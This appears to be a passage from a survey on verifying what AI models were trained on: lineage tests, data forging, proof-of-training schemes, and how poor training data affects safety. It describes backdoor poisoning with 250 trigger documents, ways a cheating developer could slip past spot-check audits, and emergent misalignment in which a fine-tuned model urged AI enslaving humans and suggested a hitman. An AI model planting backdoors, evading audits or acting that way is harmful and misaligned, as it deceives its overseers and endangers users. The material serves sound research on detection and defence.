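Kuditipudi and colleagues used this fading to develop a test of whether one model descends from another. The test has a known false-alarm rate and doesn't need any unseen text.

Suppose Alice trains a model, publishes its weights, and keeps a list of her training examples in the order the model saw them. She suspects that Bob built his chatbot from her model. Developers normally shuffle their training data, and a model predicts examples from late in training slightly better than early ones. Alice measures how well Bob's chatbot predicts each example in a large sample from her list, and calculates the correlation between these scores and the examples' positions in the list.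 If Bob's model is independent of hers, any correlation with her random order is due to chance.

The correlations in the experiments were small, mostly between 0.001 and 0.1, so the test needs many examples. With n examples, chance alone produces correlations with a standard deviation of about 1/√n. For 10,000 examples that is 0.01, so a real correlation of 0.01 could not be reliably distinguished from chance. For a million it is 0.001, and the same correlation would be ten standard deviations from zero.

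The researchers tried the test on about 40 models that developers had fine-tuned from two open families, Pythia and OLMo. For all but six, the probability of so strong a correlation arising by chance was roughly one in 100 million or less. The three models with the weakest results had also become much worse than their parents at predicting ordinary text, so their developers had escaped detection by damaging the model. The test still works if a chatbot returns text without probabilities.

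Researchers often use pythia-2.8b-deduped to study how models change during training. According to its name and documentation, it learned from a version of the Pile, a large text collection, with the duplicates removed. The test strongly suggests that it learned from the original version instead, with a p-value of 10⁻⁶⁰.

The test is harder if Alice has only some text that Bob has posted. She can count how many of its phrases match early and late parts of her training data, but this takes several hundred thousand tokens. She can also repeat the last part of her training several times with the data reshuffled, then check whether her original model finds Bob's text more predictable than the retrained copies do. This can work with a few hundred tokens. In a trial on an OLMo model with seven billion weights, 640 tokens gave a median p-value of 0.0014, but a quarter of the p-values were above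 0.06, which is weak evidence.

Alice's list is itself a record, and she could fake it by querying Bob's chatbot, sorting her examples by its scores, and presenting the result as her training order. An outsider should therefore ask for a hash of the list with a trusted timestamp from before Bob's model existed. Even a genuine list may be incomplete. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026), which calls for developers to commit to their data during training, points out that a matching order doesn't rule out undeclared data.

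### Comparing two sets of weights

An investigator who has the weights of both models can use a stronger test, described in *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025). The test relies on the random weights that developers start with when they train a model from scratch. These starting weights affect which of the model's many thousands of *hidden units* (small calculating elements) takes on which role, and fine-tuning mostly leaves those roles in place.

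The test pairs each unit in one model with the most similar unit in the other. If the models are related, unit 1 tends to pair with unit 1, unit 2 with unit 2, and so on. If they are unrelated, every possible pairing of the units is equally likely, so the investigator can calculate the exact false-alarm rate.

Zhu and colleagues compared 21 models with the same architecture and identified all 69 related pairs among the 210 possible pairs, with p-values too small for the software to represent. One of the models, Llemma, had been trained on another 750 billion tokens since its ancestor Llama 2. They also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked Mistral model, was derived from Llama 2.

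Someone who steals a model can defeat this test by renumbering the hidden units, which doesn't change the output. Zhu and colleagues therefore designed a second test that uses two sets of weights leading into each unit. A thief has to renumber both sets in the same way to keep the model working. The test matches the two models' units once with each set of weights and checks whether the two results agree. It has no mathematically guaranteed false-alarm rate, but its results on the 141 unrelated pairs of models were consistent with one, and it detected every related pair. It also worked after the researchers retrained individual layers of a model from scratch.

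These tests trace a model's weights, not its training data. Zhu and colleagues count two models as independent if they started from separate random weights, even if both were trained on the same data or one was trained on the other's output. When the researchers trained two models on the same dataset from different random weights, the tests correctly found no relationship.

### Detecting a generator's images

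Someone can also use a company's image generator to make training data for a different kind of model, such as one that sorts photographs into categories. That model produces no pictures to examine. *Training Data Provenance Verification* (Xie, Song and colleagues, 2025) proposes a test, TrainProVe, for this case. It needs only the generator and the labels that the suspect model gives to images.

TrainProVe is a method for testing whether a suspect classifier was trained on images from a particular generator. The generator's owner uses it to make a set of images and trains a second classifier on them. The owner then generates more images with different prompts and runs both classifiers on them. If the suspect's accuracy is not unusually low compared with that of the owner's classifier, the owner concludes that the suspect was trained on the generator's images.

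This logic seems unfair because it counts a failure to find a difference as evidence against the suspect model. A classifier trained on real photographs can be flagged just because it is accurate. The results suggest that this happens. TrainProVe was right more than 99 per cent of the time on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of images only 32 pixels wide, but 78.6 per cent of the time on the larger images of ImageNet-100. When the generator was Stable Diffusion, it wrongly flagged 47 of the 64 classifiers trained on real photographs.

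Across all the ImageNet-100 trials, TrainProVe wrongly flagged 207 of the 1,024 classifiers that had not used the owner's generator and missed 67 of the 256 that had. Because 80 per cent of the classifiers had not used it, clearing every classifier would have been right slightly more often. The test provides some evidence, but an owner should not accuse anyone based on its result.

| Test | What the investigator needs | Errors |
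|---|---|---|
| Membership inference | Token probabilities and comparable unseen text | No dependable false-alarm rate without the unseen text |
| Training order | The ordered training data and answers from the suspect model | Investigator sets the false-alarm rate; six of about 40 related models gave p-values above roughly one in 100 million |
| Weight comparison | Both models' weights | Investigator sets the false-alarm rate for the basic test; no misses among 69 related pairs |
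| TrainProVe on ImageNet-100 | The generator and the suspect model's labels | 20% false alarms, 26% misses |

### Why weights cannot prove that an item was never used

Suppose a patient asks a company to remove her medical record from a model, and the company says it has retrained the model without the record. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) showed in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that no one can tell from the model's weights whether this is true.

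Developers train models in many small steps. At each step, a program calculates how each example in a batch would change the weights, then applies the average change. Different batches can produce almost the same average, just as 2 and 8 have the same average as 4 and 6. The company could therefore edit its training transcript, which lists the batches and the saved weights, and replace each batch that contains the patient's record with one that has nearly the same effect. The transcript would then no longer include her record, even though the weights are unchanged. Thudi and colleagues call this *forging*.

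Large batches make forging easier because their averages vary less. If σ² measures how much the changes from single examples vary, and b is the number of examples in a batch, then for any distance ε:

P(a batch's change is ε or more from the mean) ≤ σ² / (bε²)

If σ² = 1, ε = 0.1 and the batch size is 10,000, the probability is at most 1 per cent. Two independent batches will both be within 0.1 of the mean, and so within 0.2 of each other, at least 98 per cent of the time.

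The proof shows that almost any dataset is part of some larger dataset that the developer could replace entirely with other examples, but it doesn't identify these datasets. It assumes that training averages over batches, that the original and substitute examples come from the same distribution, that the developer can choose the batch size and keep collecting data, and that whoever checks the transcript tolerates a small mismatch. In a small experiment with a model that recognizes handwritten digits, Thudi and colleagues found substitute batches of 1,000 images that reproduced a training step with an error of about one in a million.

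The result applies only to replacing one patient's record with other records of the same kind. It does not show that a model that can recite a novel could have learned it from unrelated text. A strong result from a well-calibrated membership test would also still be statistical evidence that the company used the patient's record. A forger finds substitute batches by searching for ones that lead to the weights the company already has, whereas honest training without the record would be very unlikely to produce exactly those weights.

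The company might answer such a result with a forged transcript, a tactic that *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) examines. In *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024), Suliman, Halimi and colleagues say they think existing forgeries would be easy to catch. When a checker recomputes a training step on different hardware, the result differs slightly because of rounding. To pass as genuine, a forgery must produce errors no larger than that difference, but the errors from existing methods were often several orders of magnitude larger. A perfect forgery would also have to consist of valid data, such as images with pixel values between 0 and 255. Suliman and colleagues suspect that finding such data may be computationally infeasible even for simple models, though they haven't proved it.

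This defence requires the transcript. A patient who has only the finished weights has no training steps to recompute.

### The accusation against six Chinese companies

In September 2026, the US National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of large-scale *distillation* of American models. Distillation means training one model on another's output. In their advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the agencies allege that the six companies extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok over millions of exchanges since at least late 2024. They accept that distillation is a legitimate research technique, but object that these companies hid their identity, broke the American companies' terms of use and extracted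 restricted capabilities.

Access logs can support part of this accusation. An American company's servers automatically record which account sent each request, when, and what the model answered, so the logs are good evidence of what the company sent out but weaker evidence of who received it. The agencies describe requests that went through resellers, which remove information about users, and through a grey market of proxies called "transfer stations". Connecting those accounts to DeepSeek or Alibaba takes further evidence, such as payments or shared equipment. The logs also can't show whether a company trained on the answers or used them only to compare its own model with a competitor's.

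General similarity between two models' outputs is weak evidence that one learned from the other. A Chinese model that reasons in Claude's style, or even introduces itself as Claude, may have learned to do so from the web, which is full of text from American chatbots, without its developer ever querying one. Related models can also produce quite different output. Zhu and colleagues found that the predictions of CodeLlama and its parent, Llama 2, differed more than those of two unrelated models. A more specific match would be better evidence. An American company could choose at random between two equally good phrasings whenever it answered a suspicious account, and later test whether the Chinese model favored the phrasings the company had sent. As with the newspaper's articles, the random choice would give the test a known false-alarm rate.

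Weight tests are poorly suited to checking this accusation, even though several of the six companies publish their weights. The American companies could privately compare those weights with their own. A match would suggest that someone had stolen or copied weights, which is a different accusation. The absence of a match would not rule out distillation, because under Zhu and colleagues' tests a distilled model counts as independent of its teacher. The training-order test might detect distillation, since a distilled model depends indirectly on its teacher's training, but Kuditipudi and colleagues tried it only on models that developers had built from the original weights.

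The agencies already accept that distillation is legitimate, so defending it as a standard technique would not answer the accusation. A full response would have to address the alleged use of proxies and hidden accounts, and whether the six companies trained on the answers. The best evidence on training would be the companies' own datasets, or testimony from staff who worked with the data.

It is also hard to tell how much distillation has helped. The agencies call it "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' AI strategy, and say that it makes developing a frontier model significantly faster and cheaper. Ten billion tokens would be only 0.25 per cent of a four-trillion-token training set, but a small amount of carefully chosen reasoning can matter a great deal late in training, so the volume of text doesn't settle the question. To measure distillation's contribution, someone would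 have to retrain the model without the American models' answers and compare the two versions.

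## Can a developer prove what a model was trained on?

The patient who wanted her record removed from a model had only the finished weights to examine. A training transcript would also give her the batches, the weights saved during training (*checkpoints*), and the code and settings. With these, anyone can rerun part of the training and check whether rerunning from one checkpoint produces the next.

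Rerunning the entire training run would cost about as much as the original, so a regulator could rarely afford to do it. A developer with something to hide could also supply a false training transcript. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to detect one at a small fraction of that cost.

### What counts as a proof

Suppose a developer trained a model partly on pirated books and tells a regulator that it used only licensed ones. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, named this problem *proof of training data* and set two conditions for solving it. A developer who hands over the true transcript must pass the regulator's tests with high probability. A developer who names any other dataset must fail them with high probability, however it constructs the false transcript, provided that the forgery is computationally feasible. In symbols,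 with δ₁ and δ₂ both far below ½:

P(accept | true transcript) ≥ 1 − δ₁

P(reject | false dataset) ≥ 1 − δ₂

The definition builds on *proof of learning*, a scheme from 2021 for settling who owns a model. The owner produces a transcript of the training, which a thief shouldn't be able to forge with less computing power than the original training took. A developer hiding its use of pirated books might be willing to use more than that, so Choi and colleagues set a stricter standard.

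A protocol for proving what a model was trained on needs *faithfulness* and *uniqueness*. Faithfulness means the regulator can detect checkpoints that didn't come from training on the stated data. Uniqueness means the developer can't find a different dataset that would have produced the same weights.

### Deriving the data order from the data

Uniqueness is meant to prevent forging, in which a developer replaces batches it would rather not disclose in its training record with others that have nearly the same effect on the weights. Forging works because the developer knows the weights when it picks the substitutes. Choi and colleagues prevent this by making the order of the training data depend on the data itself.

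Before training, the developer hashes every item in the dataset, joins the hashes end to end, adds a random number r, and hashes the result to get a seed:

s = H(H(d₁) ∘ H(d₂) ∘ … ∘ H(dₐ) ∘ r)

A public random-number generator turns the seed, which is computed from hashes of the training data, into the model's starting weights and the order of the data. If the developer later replaces one pirated chapter with a licensed one, the seed changes, and the new dataset gets a completely different order. The developer would then have to show that the model learned the data in this new order, which it didn't. The regulator can recompute the seed from the hashes without seeing the text.

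The researchers argue that reversing the process should be extremely hard and say they know of no working attack, but that isn't a mathematical guarantee. The method also needs a dataset that exists before training starts, which rules out reinforcement learning, where the model produces much of its own training material during training. This is a serious gap because reinforcement learning is now a large part of how companies train their leading models.

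### Testing the checkpoints

For faithfulness, the regulator can check whether each checkpoint shows signs of recent exposure to the data that supposedly produced it. Like Kuditipudi and colleagues' training-order test, this relies on a model predicting a text best just after training on it. The regulator measures how much better a checkpoint predicts an item d than it predicts text held back from training:

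M(d, W) = average loss on held-back text − loss on d

Loss measures how badly a model predicts a text, and it can be used to estimate how much the model has memorized that text. In a true training transcript, memorization of a text usually peaks at the checkpoint immediately after the model trained on it. Choi and colleagues found that 1 per cent of the data was enough to see this pattern.

The regulator can also retrain a segment by loading one checkpoint, training on the data listed for the next stretch, and comparing the result with the next checkpoint. Retraining gives much stronger evidence but takes more compute, so it makes sense to save it for suspicious segments.

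Choi and colleagues tried these tests on GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights, which they trained on 8.8 billion tokens while saving 18 checkpoints. They then falsified the transcript in several ways:

- They joined the start of one training run to the end of another. The weights jumped at the join, and the later checkpoints showed no trace of the earlier data.
- They invented intermediate checkpoints by averaging real ones. The invented checkpoints lacked the expected peaks in M.
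- They claimed data that the model hadn't trained on. The test detected this even when only 5 per cent of a segment was missing.
- They added undeclared data to one segment, either 50 per cent more web text or 5 per cent more computer code. The memorization test missed this completely, because a regulator can't test for text it doesn't know about. The weights moved unusually far in that segment, though, and retraining it exposed the difference.

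The hashing and memorization tests take about 1.3 per cent as much compute as training, not counting any retraining. They would be a real obstacle to a company trying to hide that it had trained on a million pirated books. But the paper acknowledges that they can't detect small additions, such as a single copyrighted work or the few examples that can plant a backdoor (hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers). They also can't detect small direct edits to the weights. To run the tests, the regulator has to see all the data, code and checkpoints.

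*OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a later attack that steers training towards chosen wrong answers while barely changing overall test scores. The attack got past Choi and colleagues' tests, proof of learning and another earlier method in at least one setting each. Su and colleagues were promoting a rival system, but even one successful attack shows that a method isn't secure.

### Why honest reruns disagree

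The regulator has to tolerate small rounding differences between chips, and a careful developer can cheat by keeping any discrepancies within that tolerance. The rounding differences arise because chips add numbers in different orders, and after rounding, (a + b) + c can differ in its last digits from a + (b + c).

One solution is to fix the order of every calculation. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues did this in *OPEN-1B* (2026) for a language model with 1.6 billion weights, which their company, Gensyn, trained on 400 billion tokens. They published the data, the code, a checkpoint for every 100 steps and a hash for every step. Anyone can replay a step on an ordinary graphics card or a Mac and should get exactly the same bits.

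The exactness made training about five times slower than it would have been with standard software. Replaying a typical step, which took 48 H100 chips 28 seconds, would take one H100 about 22 minutes, and the whole run had 80,957 steps. Donaghy and colleagues want many volunteers to check different steps. They write that the run's final hash "definitively proves" that training went as declared, but that is true only once somebody has replayed every step. They also describe their calculation library as proprietary, so auditors have to trust it or write their own.

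Su and colleagues kept ordinary arithmetic and measured how much honest reruns differ. They compared the *gradients*, the changes to the weights calculated from each batch, and rejected any that differed by more than honest runs on various chips do. This added 14.3 per cent to the computation, and none of the attacks they tried succeeded. However, a committee does the checking, so a model's owner has to trust that most committee members are honest, and the system doesn't keep data private during a dispute.

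### Making the record during training

In all these schemes, the developer stores large checkpoints and someone else reruns the training later. Liu and Sharma's system, Witnesses, instead does most of the checking during training. It runs a recording program alongside the training program on the developer's machines.

For each update to the weights, the recorder logs a hash of the data batch, along with short fingerprints of the weights and the optimizer's state (the running averages that training software keeps) before and after the update. It signs this record, includes a hash of the previous one, and replaces its signing key. Anyone who later altered or removed a record would break the chain.

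The program records each update, then uses a random number derived from that record to determine whether to check it. To check an update, the program restores the earlier weights, repeats the declared calculation on the declared batch, and compares the results. The developer can't cheat only on unchecked updates because it has to commit to each update before knowing whether it will be checked. The developer also gets only one attempt per registered run, because otherwise it could keep restarting until the random checks missed its false updates.

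Hashing billions of weights after every update would be slow, so the recorder makes a smaller *sketch* of them. It multiplies each weight matrix by a fixed random matrix and hashes the shorter result. Suppose the sketch reduces a row of 1,000 weights to ten numbers. Changing ten or fewer weights always changes the sketch, so a change that leaves it intact must alter at least 11. The more weights somebody changes, the more likely a spot check is to find one of them.

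Liu and Sharma tested Witnesses on models with 100 million to 2 billion weights. At the largest size, it lengthened training by at most 19 per cent and increased memory use by at most 11 per cent. Checking 1 per cent of updates caught nearly every attempt to add, remove or replace enough data to poison a model. Witnesses caught additions much more reliably than Choi and colleagues' tests did.

The finished certificate also lets a verifier check whether a particular passage was in the training data without seeing the rest. A company that had used Witnesses from the start could give the patient good evidence that it hadn't trained on her record, which the weights alone can never provide. The check matches only exact wording, so it would miss a paraphrase of her record. It also covers only this training run, so it wouldn't detect that the company had started from an older model that had learned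 from her record.

### What the verifier has to trust

Anyone relying on a Witnesses certificate has to trust the hash functions and signatures, which is reasonable. They also need the starting weights and optimizer state, and have to judge whether anything is hidden in them.

The recorder is a bigger concern. It runs on a computer that the developer controls, and the practical version relies on obfuscation, scrambling the program so that the developer can't extract its keys or alter it unnoticed. Liu and Sharma gave an AI agent eight hours to produce a false certificate, and it failed. They don't claim that the obfuscation is fully secure, and they haven't commissioned a professional audit. A slower version could use cryptographic proof instead of obfuscation.

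Witnesses is meant mainly to let researchers trust one another's results, and obfuscation may be good enough for that. But a large company facing a ban or a fine could assign a whole team to breaking the recorder. In Duranti's terms, the system adds strict control over how the record is made, but the recorder runs inside the organization with the most to gain from a false entry.

### How many updates to check

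Suppose a system checks each update with probability p, and that a check always exposes a false update. The chance of missing one false update is 1 − p, and the chance of missing all k of them is (1 − p)ᵏ. The chance of catching at least one is therefore:

P(caught) = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

| False updates (k) | Chance of catching at least one when p = 1% | Value of p needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
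| 1 | 1% | 95% |
| 5 | 5% | 45% |
| 100 | 63% | 3% |
| 300 | 95% | 1% |

The chance of catching a cheat depends on the fraction of updates checked and the number of false ones, not on the total number of updates. Checking 1 per cent will probably catch a cheat who needs hundreds of false updates, but will probably miss one who needs only five.

In the experiments behind Liu and Sharma's high detection rates, the undeclared data was spread evenly through training, which makes k as large as possible. A developer trying to hide data would pack it into as few updates as possible. In the main phase of OPEN-1B's training, each update used 1,152 passages of text. A check of 1 per cent of updates would almost certainly detect 5,000 undeclared passages if they were spread over 5,000 updates, but would have only a 5 per cent chance of detecting them if they were packed into five.

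The drawback of packing is that later training partly overwrites what the model learned in those five updates. A cheating developer could reduce this loss by putting the updates near the end of the run. The published detection rates are therefore good evidence that careless or large-scale cheating would be caught, but not that someone who has read the paper would be.

The formula can also overstate how reliable the check is. When Witnesses checks an update, it compares the sketch, the optimizer's state and one randomly chosen weight. If someone altered the weights without affecting the sketch or the state, the check would catch the change only if it picked an altered weight. Liu and Sharma's formal guarantee for this case is much weaker than the formula implies, although all their attempts to exploit the sketch failed.

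### Checking the suspicious steps first

An auditor can try to improve these odds by looking where cheating seems most likely. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *REPLAYAUDIT*, tested this for a client who pays a cloud provider to fine-tune a model. The provider records every step, saves regular checkpoints and seals the records with hashes. The auditor chooses which steps to replay only after the records are sealed. The auditor takes most of these steps from the 15 per cent with the oddest reported figures, such as a sudden change in loss, and picks the rest at random.

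In one trial, the researchers fine-tuned a model with seven billion weights for 100 steps and planted two false reports and a skipped update. The auditor drew ten steps and accepted the first seven. It then rejected step 35, where the provider had reported no change in the weights, because replaying the step showed that they had changed. The audit took about 145 seconds, compared with 363 seconds for the training. That is a lot of added time, but it should be a smaller fraction of a longer run, where the auditor can replay a smaller share of the steps.

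Using odd figures to help choose which steps to check works for some types of cheating but not others. In tests on a smaller model, with a target of a 90 per cent chance of selecting a false step, the method cut audit time by 49 and 67 per cent in two cases where the provider had used the wrong learning rate. When the provider had skipped updates, which didn't look odd, the method took 38 per cent longer than purely random checks. The researchers also set the number of checks using their knowledge of where the false steps were, which a real auditor wouldn't have. A provider who knows the method can report smooth, ordinary figures, so the purely random checks are the ones to rely on.

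With this method, a replay has to match the original training exactly, a requirement that slowed training of the seven-billion-parameter model by 13 to 50 per cent. The auditor also sees the model and the batches it replays, so the method suits a client checking work on its own data better than a regulator checking a company whose model and data are trade secrets.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A *zero-knowledge proof* lets someone show that they did a calculation correctly without revealing the numbers in it. To prove that they did a training step correctly, a developer uses software to rewrite the step as a huge set of equations. The developer *commits* to the data and weights by publishing short fingerprints of them, then answers random challenges that someone with false values would almost certainly fail. Checking the answers takes little work. For example, one common technique reduces the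 check of a sum with a billion terms to about 30 short rounds. But the developer has to process all billion terms and account for every intermediate value in the training step.

*zkDL* (2023) introduced the first such proof for training deep neural networks. Later systems have improved considerably, but generating the proofs is still very slow. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites a later system that takes about 15 minutes to prove each training step of an older image-recognition model, and calls proving every step of a large language model's training impractical.

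Fine-tuning is easier to prove when it changes only a small add-on to a fixed model. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026), a survey by the ReplayAudit researchers, reports that a system called VeriLoRA can prove one step of such fine-tuning in two to four minutes for models with 3 to 13 billion weights, which is about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. At the same ratio, proving a 90-day training run would take almost 250 years on the same number of chips. More chips would shorten the wait but not reduce the total computation, and the ratio might well be worse for full training, which changes every weight.

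In a method by Liang and colleagues, the developer commits to a finished model, an auditor then picks test passages, and the developer proves how well the model predicts them. Proving the main operations took 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion weights. The method is useful for checking claims about what a model can do, but it doesn't cover the training process, so it can't show what data the model learned from.

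Zero-knowledge proofs protect confidentiality better than the other methods here, but they don't hide everything. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) points out that they hide the data and the model but reveal the training procedure, which is often a trade secret. The person checking a proof also has to confirm that its equations cover all of training. If they leave out the data selection step, a valid proof doesn't verify that step.

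### Trusted hardware

A developer could also train a model inside a secure enclave. The chip would sign a statement identifying the program it ran, which the developer could give to a regulator without revealing the data. This would take little extra computation, but the regulator would have to trust the chip's manufacturer and the enclave's design. Su and colleagues note that researchers have found ways to attack AI programs running on such hardware.

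*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) argues that trusted hardware alone can't establish which data a developer used. This is true if the chip attests only to which program ran. A program that also hashed every batch it loaded could identify the files, but the hashes wouldn't show whether the files were labeled honestly.

Another proposal is a tamper-resistant meter inside the chip that would count calculations without identifying any data. It could show that a developer's chips had done far more work than its transcripts account for, which would be a good reason to look for an undeclared training run.

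| Method | Extra cost | Who sees the data | What the verifier has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues' tests | 1.3% of training, plus any retraining | The verifier | Statistical tests with known gaps |
| OPEN-1B | Training takes about 5 times as long | Everyone | The replay software, and auditors to cover every step |
| Witnesses | Up to 19% more time and 11% more memory | Only the developer, if it wishes | An obfuscated program on the developer's machines |
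| ReplayAudit | 13–50% more training time, plus the audit | The auditor, for the steps it replays | Random choice of steps, and luck with the rest |
| Zero-knowledge proof of fine-tuning | About 1,000 times as long per step | Only the developer | The cryptography, and that the equations are complete |
| Trusted hardware | Low | Only the developer | The chip's manufacturer and design |

### The distance to a frontier model

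The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, and the largest models are well past that. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six calculations per weight for each token, which gives about 4 × 10²¹ for OPEN-1B. The threshold is more than 2,000 times that figure, and about 1.5 million times the figure for Choi and colleagues' GPT-2. Liu and Sharma measured the overhead of Witnesses on two chips over 100 million tokens, so the overhead on the tens of thousands of chips in a large data centre is hard to predict.

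Storage is another obstacle to replaying a frontier run. At OPEN-1B's precision, a checkpoint of a trillion-weight model would take up about 10 terabytes, and a long run might need hundreds of them. Su and colleagues cut storage almost 2,000-fold by keeping evidence only every 2,000 steps, but whoever checks a stretch of training then has to replay all 2,000 steps.

Recording and selective replay seem closest to practical use, since they add at most tens of per cent to the cost of training. They still need testing on far larger runs, and reinforcement learning needs more work. Zero-knowledge proofs of a whole frontier run are much further off. Trusted hardware is fast enough, but governments would need chips that resist attack by their owners. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) ranks cryptographic proof of training and on-chip meters among the least mature of 20 mechanisms.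 Ansari estimates that the least mature ones will take 18 months to four years to develop and about four more years to reach wide use, which would be in the early 2030s even if work had begun at once. Ansari also argues that governments shouldn't wait for tamper-proof chips, because nuclear inspectors manage with seals that merely show when someone has tampered with them.

### What a perfect proof would show

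Suppose all these problems are solved, and the developer who bought the 10,000 medical answers proves that it trained its model only on the vendor's file. The proof would establish that running this code on these bytes produced these weights. It would not reveal that 480 of the answers came from a chatbot, even though the manifest attributes them to doctors.

Akgül and colleagues try to narrow this gap by tying their proof to a manifest that lists each item's source and licence. The developer can then prove, for example, that it stayed within a limit on how much data it used from each source. But the software accepts these labels without checking them, as the AIBoMGen platform does. Akgül and colleagues call verification of training "hollow without credible claims about the *data*".

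The same is true of OPEN-1B, the most open of these training runs. Donaghy and colleagues combined four public datasets and relied mostly on the filtering that the datasets' makers had already done. One dataset is a collection of code described as permissively licensed. Volunteers could replay all 80,957 training steps without learning whether the programmers who wrote that code had agreed to the licence.

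A proof would still save an investigator from examining the wrong data. Someone who interviews the doctors, or checks the drug doses in their answers, would know that the model was trained on the file they are examining.

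## Does a verified training history show that a model is safe?

Suppose a developer gives a regulator a record of every document, setting and update in a new chatbot's training, and one of the methods for proving training data has confirmed that this training produced the chatbot's weights. The regulator wants to know whether the chatbot will deceive its users, help someone build a weapon or sabotage the code it writes.

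A verified training history can't show that a model is safe, though it can rule out some causes of bad behaviour and suggest where to look for others. Nobody can yet reliably predict a model's behaviour from its training data. The harmful part of the data may be too small to find, or it may be easy to see but have effects that no reader would expect. Provenance records are most valuable for data that another AI model wrote, because such data can look harmless and still pass on that model's faults.

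### A few hundred documents among millions

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the number of poisoned documents matters far more than their share of the training data. People used to measure data poisoning as a percentage, which suggested that very large datasets offered some protection. The researchers trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights from scratch on data that included documents in which a trigger phrase came just before gibberish. If the attack worked, the model wrote normally until a prompt contained the trigger, and then produced gibberish.

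The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models saw over 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. The 250 documents made up only 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's training tokens. When the researchers fine-tuned an existing chat model, increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 also made little difference to how many poisoned examples an attacker needed.

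An inspector would struggle to find so few documents by sampling. The largest model learned from about 260 billion tokens, or 260 million documents if the average document has 1,000 tokens. A random sample of a million documents would have only a 62 per cent chance of including any of the 250, and the inspector would need about 3.1 million for a 95 per cent chance. Sixty answers were enough for the medical dataset because nearly 5 per cent of its answers came from a chatbot. Software can scan millions of documents and easily spot gibberish, but an attacker with a more useful goal would probably write something less conspicuous.

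A complete record is much more useful once someone suspects a problem. If a chatbot behaves oddly whenever a user types a certain phrase, investigators can search the training data for the phrase, find out where the documents came from and warn other developers who used them. Souly and colleagues note that the attacker has to choose the poisoned documents before the defender inspects the data and the model. The defender loses this advantage if the developer hasn't kept the data.

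The experiments don't show that 250 documents can compromise every commercial chatbot. The researchers planted simple behaviours, and more complicated ones may need more examples. They also didn't test whether the backdoors would survive the safety training that companies give a model before release. In one experiment, further training on clean data slowly weakened the backdoor.

### Narrow training with broad effects

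In the poisoning experiments, the training documents contained examples of the behaviour they caused. But a model can also learn to behave badly in ways that appear nowhere in its training data.

Betley, Warncke and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which every answer was code with a security flaw and no comment or explanation (*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, *Nature*, 2026). As expected, the model learned to write insecure code, and did so more than 80 per cent of the time. But it also began to give malicious answers to harmless questions unrelated to code. It wrote that AI should enslave humans, and it suggested that a user who was tired of her husband hire a hitman.

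On a selected set of questions, about 20 per cent of its answers were *misaligned*, meaning they went against what its developers and users would want. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. With the newer GPT-4.1, the rate was about 50 per cent. The researchers call this *emergent misalignment*.

Betley and colleagues then trained a model on the same insecure code but changed the requests so that the user explicitly asked for code with security flaws, for example to teach a class. This model did not become broadly misaligned. They suggest that the assistant's apparent intent explains the difference, because it seems to be secretly harming the user in the first dataset but is doing what the user asked in the second.

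This makes it hard to judge a dataset from a description. "6,000 programs with security flaws" describes both datasets accurately, and a hash of the code alone would be the same for both. A fuller record would include the requests, but the regulator would still have to know that such a small difference in their wording could matter so much.

One explanation is that broad misbehaviour is easier to learn. Soligo et al. (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, trained models that learned only the narrow fault, but they had to add a penalty to the training. Without the penalty, training favoured general misalignment, which fitted the data better and was more robust to small disturbances.

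Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found the same problem in models trained by reinforcement learning, not only in those fine-tuned on written examples. But other developers can't assume that the 20 and 50 per cent figures will hold for their own models. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) points out that the rate depends on the dataset, the model and the training setup, and that a single rate doesn't show which kinds of misbehaviour it counts.

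### Can anyone predict behaviour from the data?

Insecure code looks like an obvious risk in hindsight. A regulator with a verified record would need to recognise such risks beforehand.

Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, tested how well AI models can predict whether fine-tuning will make failures such as deception or flattery more common. Each of the benchmark's more than 5,000 questions names a model, a fine-tuning dataset and a type of failure. The forecaster estimates the probability that training on the dataset will make the failure noticeably more common. The researchers knew the answers because they had carried out the training.

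The researchers scored forecasters by *AUROC*, the chance that a forecaster gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen case where the failure appeared than to one where it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5. Leading AI models given 100 examples from the dataset scored between 0.48 and 0.65. On a test set where half the cases went wrong, GPT-5.6 Sol was right 48.8 per cent of the time and Claude Fable 5 51 per cent.

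A more elaborate system did better, scoring 0.80 and getting about 70 per cent of its predictions right. An AI auditor searched the whole dataset and reported its worst patterns. Another step rated how strongly and how broadly those patterns pushed towards misbehaviour. A simple statistical formula then combined these ratings with how common each failure usually is and how often the model showed it before training.

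That is good enough to help a developer decide which datasets to examine more closely, but not to certify that a chatbot is safe. The datasets had only 1,000 examples each, a tiny fraction of what a commercial model learns from, and the researchers measured misbehaviour with multiple-choice questions. When they used the system to remove suspicious examples from a real collection of chats, models trained on the rest usually did better on the multiple-choice test, but the benefit in simulated conversations was unclear. Both of the named AI models already have successors, which may be better forecasters.

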